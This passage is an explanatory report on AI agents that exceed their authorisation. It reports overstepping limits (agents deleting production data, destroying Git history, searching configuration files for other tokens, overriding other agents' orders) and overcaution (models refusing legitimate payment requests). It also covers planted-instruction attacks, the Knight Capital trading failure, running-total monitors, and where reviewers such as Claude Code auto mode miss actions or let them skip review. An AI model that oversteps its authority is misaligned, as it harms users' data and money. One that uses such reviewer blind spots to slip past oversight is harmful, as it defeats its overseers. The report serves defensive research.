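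The test environment did not block the unauthorised actions. A simulated user answered the agent's questions, refused proposals outside the contract, and otherwise stayed silent. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results. A person who checked 100 runs agreed with its verdict on violations in 97 of them.

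Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best set-up to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Violations were about as common in runs where the agent completed the task, occurring in 1,209 of 6,327 (19.1%).

| Runs | Violations | Compared with | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% | Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| Unauthorised action does direct harm | 17.9% | It does no direct harm | 20.8% |
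| Malicious pressure | 17.6% | Ordinary pressure | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% | It did not | 21.6% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. Ordinary pressures caused violations more often than planted instructions did, so many violations would still occur even with defences against planted instructions.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised. Every task came from a known failure or a variation on one and included a pressure to overstep, so the rate for everyday requests could be much lower. However, the count misses any overstepping not listed in O. Runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so they may not reproduce failures like Yue's that develop over a long session.

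An agent can exceed its authorisation without doing direct harm, and tasks where this happened accounted for 36.6% of the violations. An agent can also do harm that its user authorised, as MJ Rathbun may have done.

Tighter permissions could have prevented some of these violations. For example, an agent with read-only access to the forum cannot publish a reply. In other tasks, whether an action is a violation depends on how the request is interpreted. One user asked the agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human checker labeled this a violation, but the judging model did not. A developer writing a scope predicate for that request would have had to decide in advance whether the agent could include those details.

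### Telling agents what to check

AuthorizationBench did not test any remedy. Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, even after adjustment for model, harness, effort and domain, but Zhang and colleagues present this only as an association. Agents may have asked more often in tasks where the boundary was easier to notice. The simulated user also refused every listed violation it was asked about, and real users do not always refuse.

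In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote a policy in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved the agent's steps one by one. The size of the gap is uncertain because this figure comes from an early sample of 94 people, only 16 of whom wrote policies. When prompted about an overreaching action, the policy writers approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the others.

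Another remedy is to tell the agent which conditions to check. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) pairs simulated companies so that the same request is authorised in one and unauthorised in the other. For example, an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The agent may open the recipient's confidential bank details only if the company has verified the recipient, and a separate record shows whether it has. To pass, the agent must complete the payment in the company where the request is authorised and do nothing forbidden in the other.

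The best of 11 model set-ups passed 59.8% of the pairs on 100 tasks. In the unauthorised versions, 78.3% of violations came from reading protected information too early, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the agent had gathered enough evidence. An agent could correctly refuse the payment but still commit a violation by opening the bank details first. Some models also refused legitimate requests, including the two GPT 6.2 set-ups, which refused 31.8% and 45.2% of them.

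Zhao and Lin then told the agents which checks were required, but not what the results were. On 12 separate tasks with protected records, this short instruction raised the success rates of four models from 30.6–86.1% to 97.2–100%. However, someone has to know which check matters before the agent starts. A company that knows this can often build the check into the record system, which would then refuse to open an unverified recipient's bank details whatever the agent did.

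General rules seem to help less. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arranged care for patients and could read a guide on when to obtain consent. Agents that read it still broke a permission rule in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for agents that did not. The comparison is observational, so the guide may not have caused even this difference. In runs that achieved every required outcome, the first breach typically came 42% of the way through, so agents were not breaking rules only at the end.

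### Separate credentials, delays and backups

The mechanical measures that would have helped PocketOS do not depend on the model following an instruction. The simplest is to give an agent working in staging a credential that works only there, and to keep production credentials out of every file it can read. The agent's mistaken guess would then have produced an error message. Separating credentials this way does not help when the agent's job is in production, where a token limited to particular operations is more useful.

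Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his examples is typing the volume's name, but an agent could easily do that. A code sent to the owner's phone would work better, as long as the agent cannot read the phone's messages. But Abdelwahab points out that automated deployment scripts rely on Railway's API to carry out authenticated requests immediately. A required confirmation would interrupt those scripts.

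A delay avoids that problem because the request succeeds at once and the data disappears later. Railway already held deletions made through its dashboard for 48 hours, but those made through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window did not cover API deletions. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to API deletions and backups. Tom's Hardware read Railway's statement as an admission of some responsibility.

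Abdelwahab has published a simplified version of the code for delayed deletion. It marks the volume with a future deletion time and leaves it in place until then. The delay can confuse whoever asked for the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes repeating the command because the volume still appeared in the list. An agent might do the same, or look for a more drastic method. Railway also emails the owner a restoration link, which gives a person the chance to notice an unwanted deletion.

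Crane noticed within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have saved his data and spared his customers the disruption that Saturday. It would not help an owner who notices after the 48 hours have passed. It also would not help if the agent kept the volume but emptied the database inside it, because there would be no volume deletion for Railway to delay.

Backups cover those cases if the agent's credentials cannot delete them. The backups PocketOS could see belonged to the same volume as the data. In the September incident, the agent reportedly destroyed the file history that Git had stored on the developer's computer, leaving only a list of file names. Copies in several data centres may not be enough if one account controls them all. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes Google Cloud deleting a $124 billion fund's data despite replication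 between regions. No AI agent was involved, and the fund recovered because it also kept a backup with another company.

An owner also needs to test that the backup works, as TV4's failed backup shows. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Code deleted 2.5 years of the developer Grigorev's records, along with the database snapshots he had counted on. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data in about a day. Grigorev now plans regular restore tests and has added protection against deletion. He also reviews the agent's plans and runs any destructive step himself, so the few actions that most need a consequence review get one.

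A deletion can destroy all changes made since the newest usable backup. With daily backups, PocketOS would have risked losing at most a day of changes instead of three months. Even with a recent backup, restoring one system does not restore the others that depend on it. After Crane restored the old backup, newer customers were missing from his database while the payment company Stripe continued to bill them. He expected reconciling the records to take weeks.

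### Which actions can be undone

GoEX, a research prototype from 2024, applied the idea of undo to agents more generally. It let an agent act first and a person check the result afterwards and reverse the action if possible. For actions that could not be reversed, it limited the possible damage. How far this works depends on the action. Undoing an action restores the earlier state, while compensating for it leaves the action in place and makes up for some or all of the loss.

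| Action | Can someone undo it? | Can someone compensate for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Yes, if a usable copy survives | Partly, by rebuilding the data from other records |
| Payment | Sometimes, before it settles | Usually, if the recipient or a bank returns the money |
| Sent email | Only if the mail system delays sending | Sometimes, with a correction or an apology |
| Disclosed secret | No | Partly for a password, rarely for a private fact |

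Deletion is the most reversible of the four, but only if someone has already prepared a way to restore the data. A harness could require a recent, tested backup before it allows any deletion in production.

A refund returns the money but doesn't necessarily undo the harm of having been without it. A person whose agent pays the wrong landlord may get the money back after losing the flat. A refund also depends on someone else's cooperation, which a fraudster will not give. Holding large payments to new recipients for a day would allow some of these transfers to be cancelled before the money is lost, but would also delay legitimate payments.

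A sender can cancel an email while it waits in an outbox, but once the recipient has read it, the sender can only send a follow-up. A correction may fully repair a wrong meeting time, but a false accusation may still affect how the recipient sees the person accused, even after it is corrected.

A disclosed password stops working once its owner changes it, though this does not reverse anything an intruder did before then. Nobody can replace a diagnosis or a home address. Disclosure can also occur before the agent sends anything outside the company. In Zhao and Lin's payment task, opening the bank details was itself the violation, so any check on such a record has to come before the agent reads it.

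## Valid orders that did harm together: Knight Capital and the market access rule

Some harms build up from many actions that would each do little damage alone. On 1 August 2012, an automated system at the US broker Knight Capital traded 397 million shares by mistake in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The system was a conventional program that followed fixed rules, not an AI agent. The case is useful because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, documented it in detail, and because a rule meant to limit such losses was already in force.

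### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received customers' orders, called parent orders, and filled them by sending smaller child orders to exchanges. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each.

The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the error to old code called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The code originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. Without the count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after filling the parent order.

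In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for retail orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg.

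Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

SMARS turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 trades per parent order and roughly 100 shares per trade. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It also had a short position of $3.15 billion in 74 others, having sold shares it did not own and would have to buy later.

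A check on individual orders could have stopped some of this. Many of the child orders were short sales that Knight had not marked as short or arranged to borrow shares for, both of which US rules require. The SEC's findings list no such fault in the purchases. They were a problem because Knight had already bought what its customers wanted, which a check could not have detected from any single child order.

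### What the market access rule requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to exchanges without any checks. The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), applies to brokers' own trading as well. It requires checks that reject bad orders before they reach the market, and the broker must control those checks directly, with limited exceptions. The SEC found that Knight had failed in six ways:

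| Requirement | Finding at Knight |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit | No automatic link between firm-wide limits and the sending of orders |
| Reject orders that look wrong in price or size, singly or over a short period, or that look like duplicates | No adequate check on orders leaving SMARS |
| Maintain procedures to manage the risks of market access | No second check of new code and no guidance for staff in an emergency |
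| Keep a written description of the controls | Incomplete and in places inaccurate |
| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned |
| Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC accepted was a drafting error |

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described it as its first enforcement action under the rule.

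Knight had a limit that could have prevented most of the loss. The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but no software stopped trading when the account passed it. The final positions totaled $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. At that rate, an enforced limit would have stopped the trading within a second.

Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed positions only after trades, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

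### A limit on each order and a limit on the total

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), published when it adopted the rule, contains an example close to what happened at Knight two years later. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes. Each order is worth $6,000. Suppose the broker has a limit of $10,000 per order and a limit of $1 million on the total. If nothing blocked the orders, the two checks would give these results:

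| Order number | Value | Running total | Per-order limit | Total limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | $6,000 | Pass | Pass |
| 166 | $6,000 | $996,000 | Pass | Pass |
| 167 | $6,000 | $1,002,000 | Pass | Fail |
| 120,000 | $6,000 | $720,000,000 | Pass | Fail |

The total limit stops the program after about a sixth of a second, while the per-order limit never stops it. Lowering the per-order limit would not solve the problem, because keeping 120,000 orders under $1 million in total would take a limit of $8.33 per order, which is too low to buy even one $20 share.

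The broker also has to decide what counts toward a limit. The position limits for Knight's trading groups left out orders that had not yet traded. In the SEC's example, if reports of completed trades arrive half a second late, the program can send another 500 orders, worth $3 million, before the first trade appears in the total. The check should therefore add each order to the total before sending it, much as a spending cap has to reserve money before a payment.

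Offsetting positions can also hide the size of the problem. If Knight had subtracted its short positions from its long positions, its $6.65 billion of exposure would have appeared as $350 million.

### What a monitor can enforce

A total limit is one of many rules that a program can enforce by watching another program's actions. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules can be enforced this way. Schneider's monitor checks each step a program is about to take, keeps a record of the earlier steps, and can end the run before the new step happens. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

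Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if two conditions hold. Each run must comply or fail on its own, whatever happens in other runs. Every failure must also become definite at some particular step, so that nothing the program does afterwards can put it right. In symbols, if P is the set of runs that comply and σ is a run that does not, then

σ ∉ P ⟹ there is a step i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ,

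where σ[..i] is the run up to step i. Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file yet. But it has to recognise every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be hidden deep in the system.

A position limit meets both conditions. If a firm's position passes $2 million at step i, later sales can shrink the position but cannot change the fact that it broke the limit. For a program that only buys, a few lines are enough to enforce the limit:

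```
total = 0
for each proposed order of value v:
    if total + v > limit: stop
    total = total + v
    send the order
```

The conditions are necessary but not always sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to prevent the forbidden step. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time continues to pass.

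Suppose Knight had wanted SMARS to follow the rule "do not distort the price". In 75 stocks, Knight's mistaken trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those stocks, they made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

One difficulty is that other traders also move prices. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a refinement of Schneider's model that separates events a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe. Knight could have held back its own orders but not those of other traders.

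A greater difficulty is that distortion is the difference between the actual price and what the price would have been without Knight's orders, which nobody can observe. The SEC makes the same comparison when it describes the harm, writing that some traders got worse prices "than they would have in the absence of these executions". Others got better prices. Schneider shows that rules about information flow, such as the scheduling assistant's duty to hide why its user is busy, fail for a similar reason, because they too compare different runs. An analyst could estimate the unobserved price with a model of the market, but the check would be only as accurate as the estimate.

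A firm can replace such a rule with one that a monitor can enforce. For example, SMARS could have rejected any order that would take Knight above 10% of a stock's volume over the past five minutes. This would probably have prevented much of the distortion in the 75 stocks. But it would also block harmless orders in rarely traded stocks, and the first order of the day would always fail unless the firm exempted it. A small order within the limit could still move the price at a quiet moment.

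The same division appears in the tool calls of AI agents. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to an assistant that sends email and makes payments. Software can exactly enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, but not a ban on emailing personal data to strangers, because a fallible judge has to decide which texts contain personal data. Even an exactly enforced cap limits only the quantity it counts, so an agent capped at $100 per recipient could still send $5,000 by paying 50 recipients.

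### Running totals for a single agent

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of cumulative harm by an AI agent. An attacker plants text in a log, and the text leads the agent to keep restarting a service. The agent has permission to restart the service, and one restart may be useful, but repeated restarts keep it unavailable.

RATION, a security system for AI agents, keeps running totals for each task. If the user asks for at most three emails, it blocks the fourth. Users rarely limit the number of tool calls, so RATION sets a threshold from past harmless runs of similar tasks, by default the 95th percentile of their call counts. An agent that reaches this threshold has to reconsider its next call, and RATION then raises the threshold by half. On DTap, the hardest of the four benchmarks, RATION reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% without lowering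 the agents' success on their tasks.

The rising threshold avoids stopping unusual but legitimate work, but it is not a firm cap. After five interventions, it is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times its original value. An explicit limit from the user does not rise this way.

### Agents that share a resource

Several agents can also do harm together even when each serves its own user reasonably well. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Worse Together* with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings. The agents share a compute budget in 25 scenarios, a clinic's calendar in 24, and a group order or booking in 25. The other 3 scenarios involve a queue of code changes with a cutoff for the next release.

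In one of the compute scenarios, four users have 92 jobs that together need 288 million tokens of model output, but the budget is 100 million. The average user needs 72 million, which would fit on its own. As with the $6,000 orders, the problem appears only in the total.

Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, and teams without messages collapsed completely in two of them. The size of the gap varied with the model and the setting.

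The group orders show one way that teams fail. In each scenario, one user makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as the teams did. *Worse Together* reports that the request was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed team runs, but was in that agent's context in only 47% to 67%. Teams fulfilled the request in 56% to 68% of runs where that agent had seen it and in 19% to 36% of runs where it had not.

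Agents also overrode each other, for instance by removing an item that another agent's user had asked for. This happened at least once in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. Letting each agent change only its own user's items could prevent many of these edits, but it would not help with decisions the group has to make together, such as when to eat or how to split a bill. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of team runs, although another Claude model judged which claims were unsupported and nobody checked its judgements against human ratings. The experiment does not establish that either behaviour caused the worse results.

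To test remedies, Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders that teams of Claude agents had failed:

| Change | Requests kept, Opus 5 | Requests kept, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, a plain rerun | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody can place the order with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Schneider's monitor could enforce the ban on placing orders while messages are unread, because the ban depends only on which messages have arrived and which the agent has read. The ban cannot make the agent follow what it reads, and more than a quarter of the reruns still failed.

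A lead made little difference to the group orders, probably because a lead can also order before reading its messages. In the compute setting, however, teams did better with a lead and clearly stated priorities. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) also found that naming one agent as safety lead raised teams' safety scores by 26 percentage points. About three-quarters of that gain came from agents testing for harm, discovering it and fixing it more often. A document of safety guidance raised scores by 15 points, but almost none of that gain came from those behaviours.

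Using one coordinator for everyone avoids many of these failures, but the coordinator needs access to every user's calendar, money or files. A mistake or a planted instruction can therefore affect all users.

### Reviewing a sequence of actions

A reviewer needs an action's content and context to judge it. Judging a sequence also requires a running total of whatever causes the harm, such as money at risk, restarts or messages to one person. The total has to be stored where the agent cannot change it, and someone has to retest it whenever the software changes. Knight's router once had a suitable count but lost it in a routine revision.

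The total, like a spending cap, also has to cover every agent that can add to it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends a check outside the agents that applies across a whole organisation and takes earlier actions into account. That check does not cover agents that belong to different people, as in a group order. In that case, the platform that hosts the shared cart or calendar is better placed to keep the total, because every agent's changes pass through it.

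Finally, someone must be able to stop the system and know when to do so. Knight's technicians had no instructions on when to disconnect SMARS, so they looked for the fault while it kept trading. SMARS averaged about 89,000 trades a minute, so ten minutes of investigation allowed almost 900,000 more. An automatic stop at a preset total is fast enough, and a person can then decide whether to restart. But stopping does not reverse completed trades. When SMARS stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and its loss depended on the prices at which it could close them.

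## Reviewers that judge allowed actions one by one

A running total can stop an agent that trades too much or restarts a service too often, but only if someone knew in advance what to count. A reviewer can catch other harmful actions by reading each action before it runs and judging whether it should go ahead. For coding agents, this reviewer used to be the user, who approved or denied each prompt, but now it is often a second model.

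Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and tended to stop paying attention to them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a model makes most of the approval decisions instead. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

### What auto mode reviews

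Auto mode runs some actions without review, including reading and searching files, which change nothing, and anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. Auto mode does not apply very broad user rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

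Several harms from earlier sections would therefore never reach the reviewer. The attacker's signing key, for example, went into an ordinary source file. A wrong ledger entry, or "No known allergies" in a patient's summary, would also skip review if the file were in the project folder.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, which could sway the verdict, and the results of earlier tool calls, which may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate scan checks those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to redirect the agent. When Anthropic tested other combinations, a reviewer that saw the explanations and results did worse on overreaching actions. One that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested.

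Without tool outputs, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. It also cannot compare a blog post with the GitHub records the post describes, or a ledger entry with a bank statement, so it cannot replace claim-checking or reconciliation. The reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does see tool outputs and can look up missing facts, though OpenAI says it rarely looks them up.

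Auto mode's instructions contain more than twenty rules on what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or changing shared systems. The reviewer checks each action against these rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then decides whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent gets a login error and starts searching configuration files for other tokens, which auto mode is meant to block. The PocketOS incident was similar but happened in a different product.

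### Two stages and what follows a refusal

The reviewer is first told to give a one-word answer and to err on the side of blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless actions stopped | 8.5% | 0.4% |
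| 52 real overreaching actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. A 17% miss rate means about nine were missed, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something in the session for consent. For example, a user had written "Clean up the PR", and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history.

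After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block, so a mistaken refusal usually leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

Codex works similarly but reviews only actions that would leave its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After these refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach.

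### How many stops are justified

Suppose an agent takes N actions and a share p of them are harmful. Let f be the reviewer's false positive rate and m its false negative rate. On average:

- justified stops = N × p × (1 − m)
- mistaken stops = N × (1 − p) × f
- harmful actions let through = N × p × m

With auto mode's rates, f = 0.004 and m = 0.17, 10,000 actions give these results:

| Harmful actions | Justified stops | Mistaken stops | Share of stops justified | Harmful actions let through |
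|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40.0 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40.0 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 83 | 39.6 | 68% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 830 | 36 | 96% | 170 |

When 10 actions are harmful, the reviewer stops about 8 of them and lets about 2 through. It also stops about 40 harmless actions. The reviewer wrongly stops only 1 harmless action in 250, but most of its stops are still mistaken when fewer than about 1 action in 209 is harmful.

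A reviewer can be worthwhile even if most of its stops are mistaken. In the second row, it causes about 40 retries and prevents 8 overreaching actions, one of which might have deleted a database. Using the first stage alone would catch one more harmful action but make about 849 mistaken stops. If the full reviewer's errors are independent, it still has a 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or 84%, chance of missing at least one of the ten harmful actions.

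The calculation combines two rates that Anthropic measured on different samples, and it assumes that harmful actions in ordinary traffic are about as hard to recognise as the 52. It also counts every justified stop as harm prevented, although the agent might then take another harmful action.

By August 2026, Anthropic had given the reviewer more information about the state of an action's target (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It is now told whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything there, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After changes of this kind, the reviewer's miss rate on synthetic attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. The announcement does not give a new false positive rate for ordinary work.

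### Limits that the user never stated

A reviewer's error rates also depend on how clearly users state what they want. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The tasks included cancelling jobs and deleting old files, often with vague instructions. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete stale files for certain tickets, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own files.

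The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went outside the answer key's limits. They blocked these actions about as often as permitted ones, so the test gave no significant evidence that they could tell the two apart. Their verdicts also varied from run to run. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. A reviewer could only have guessed it, so calling these approvals mistakes is a little harsh. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence stating the limit, for example that the agent may delete only development files that belong to a certain person and project. They had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again:

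| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed, before | After | Permitted actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These results are close to the best case because the sentences came from the answer key. Using a stronger reviewer model did not help in the same way. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict whenever the second stage required one, and Claude Code blocks an action when the verdict is missing.

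Stating the limit also helped the agents, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with it. A limit this precise could also become a scope predicate. If the storage system records who owns each file, it can use that record instead of a model to block the deletion of other people's files.

### Running a command before approving it

Sometimes a reviewer lacks information about what a command will do. For example, `make clean` follows instructions in a project's Makefile, so it might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer called Caper that finds out what a command does by running it first.

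Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files, then runs the agent's command in the container with the network switched off. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which connections it attempted. A model compares this report with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

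On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% of runs with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. Wu and colleagues also wrote 102 tasks in which a project's tool damages files, and paired each with a version in which the same command is harmless. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the existing systems. Caper blocked 1 of the 102 harmless versions. One of the six existing systems was auto mode, but its reviewer ran on an OpenAI model, so the comparison does not measure Anthropic's version.

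A trial run works for actions whose effects stay inside the container. It can show that a program is trying to contact a server, but not how a maintainer would react to a blog post or whether a patient's summary is correct.

### AgentTrust's division between rules and a model

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes lexical threats, which a fixed pattern can identify, from semantic threats, where the same command can be harmless or harmful. A command to erase the whole file system is a lexical threat. A command to read a stored password is semantic, because an engineer might run it to repair a fault and a thief might run it to break in. Fixed rules handle the lexical threats with little computation, and a model reviews the actions that the rules leave undecided.

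AgentTrust's rules alone missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in a test set of 630 actions of the kind they were written for. Adding a model that could make a verdict stricter only when it was confident reduced this to 0.9% and left the false alarm rate at 2.1%. On 189 less familiar actions, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 22.4% of the harmless ones. The model with the best overall accuracy on that set missed 4.6% and raised false alarms on 1.7%, so AgentTrust relies mainly on the model for less familiar actions.

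To test whether more rules would close the gap, Yang wrote an extra set for cloud systems. Overall accuracy on the 189 actions rose from 48% to 56%, but accuracy did not change for databases, software packages or monitoring. Yang concludes that no number of rules can handle semantic threats. The results only partly support this, because accuracy rose by 12 and 13 percentage points in two other categories that the paper labels semantic. The logical argument is stronger, since any check that reads only the command treats identical commands alike. A model has the same limit unless it is also given the user's request or the surrounding session.

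AgentTrust can allow an action, allow it with a warning, hold it for a person to review, or block it. In uncertain cases where the action is probably legitimate, it should at most warn or ask for review, because an unnecessary warning takes a moment's attention while an unnecessary block stops useful work. AgentTrust blocked no harmless action in a simulation of 45,000 actions, although the simulation reused verdicts from a much smaller test set.

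Yang counts a dangerous action that receives only a warning as a miss, because the action still runs. A warning may be enough when an agent deletes data that has a tested backup, but it comes too late when the agent discloses a diagnosis or publishes an accusation. Holding those actions for a person to review is safer, provided that the person pays attention.

### People as reviewers

Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not show that people review badly. To measure how often people miss a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and the command never ran.

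Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the harmful command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their overall false negative rate was 86.4%, so they would have let through 8 or 9 of the 10 harmful actions in the earlier calculation.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused 6 of those. If the two had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

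Paid testers with no project of their own at stake may be less careful than developers at work, and Anthropic has an interest in the comparison. Its data from real use supports the same conclusion. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of prompts. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

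Experience can make reviewers less demanding. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on individual lines. This happened even though the proposed changes did not get smaller and approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects. Habit would explain the rise, but reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), participants' repeated approvals could reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a system should not treat them as permission to approve the same thing in future.

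How well people judge an action also depends on what they are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports, and in 31 of them users had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effects on their files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. They may reject many plans for reasons other than safety, but they evidently read the plans.

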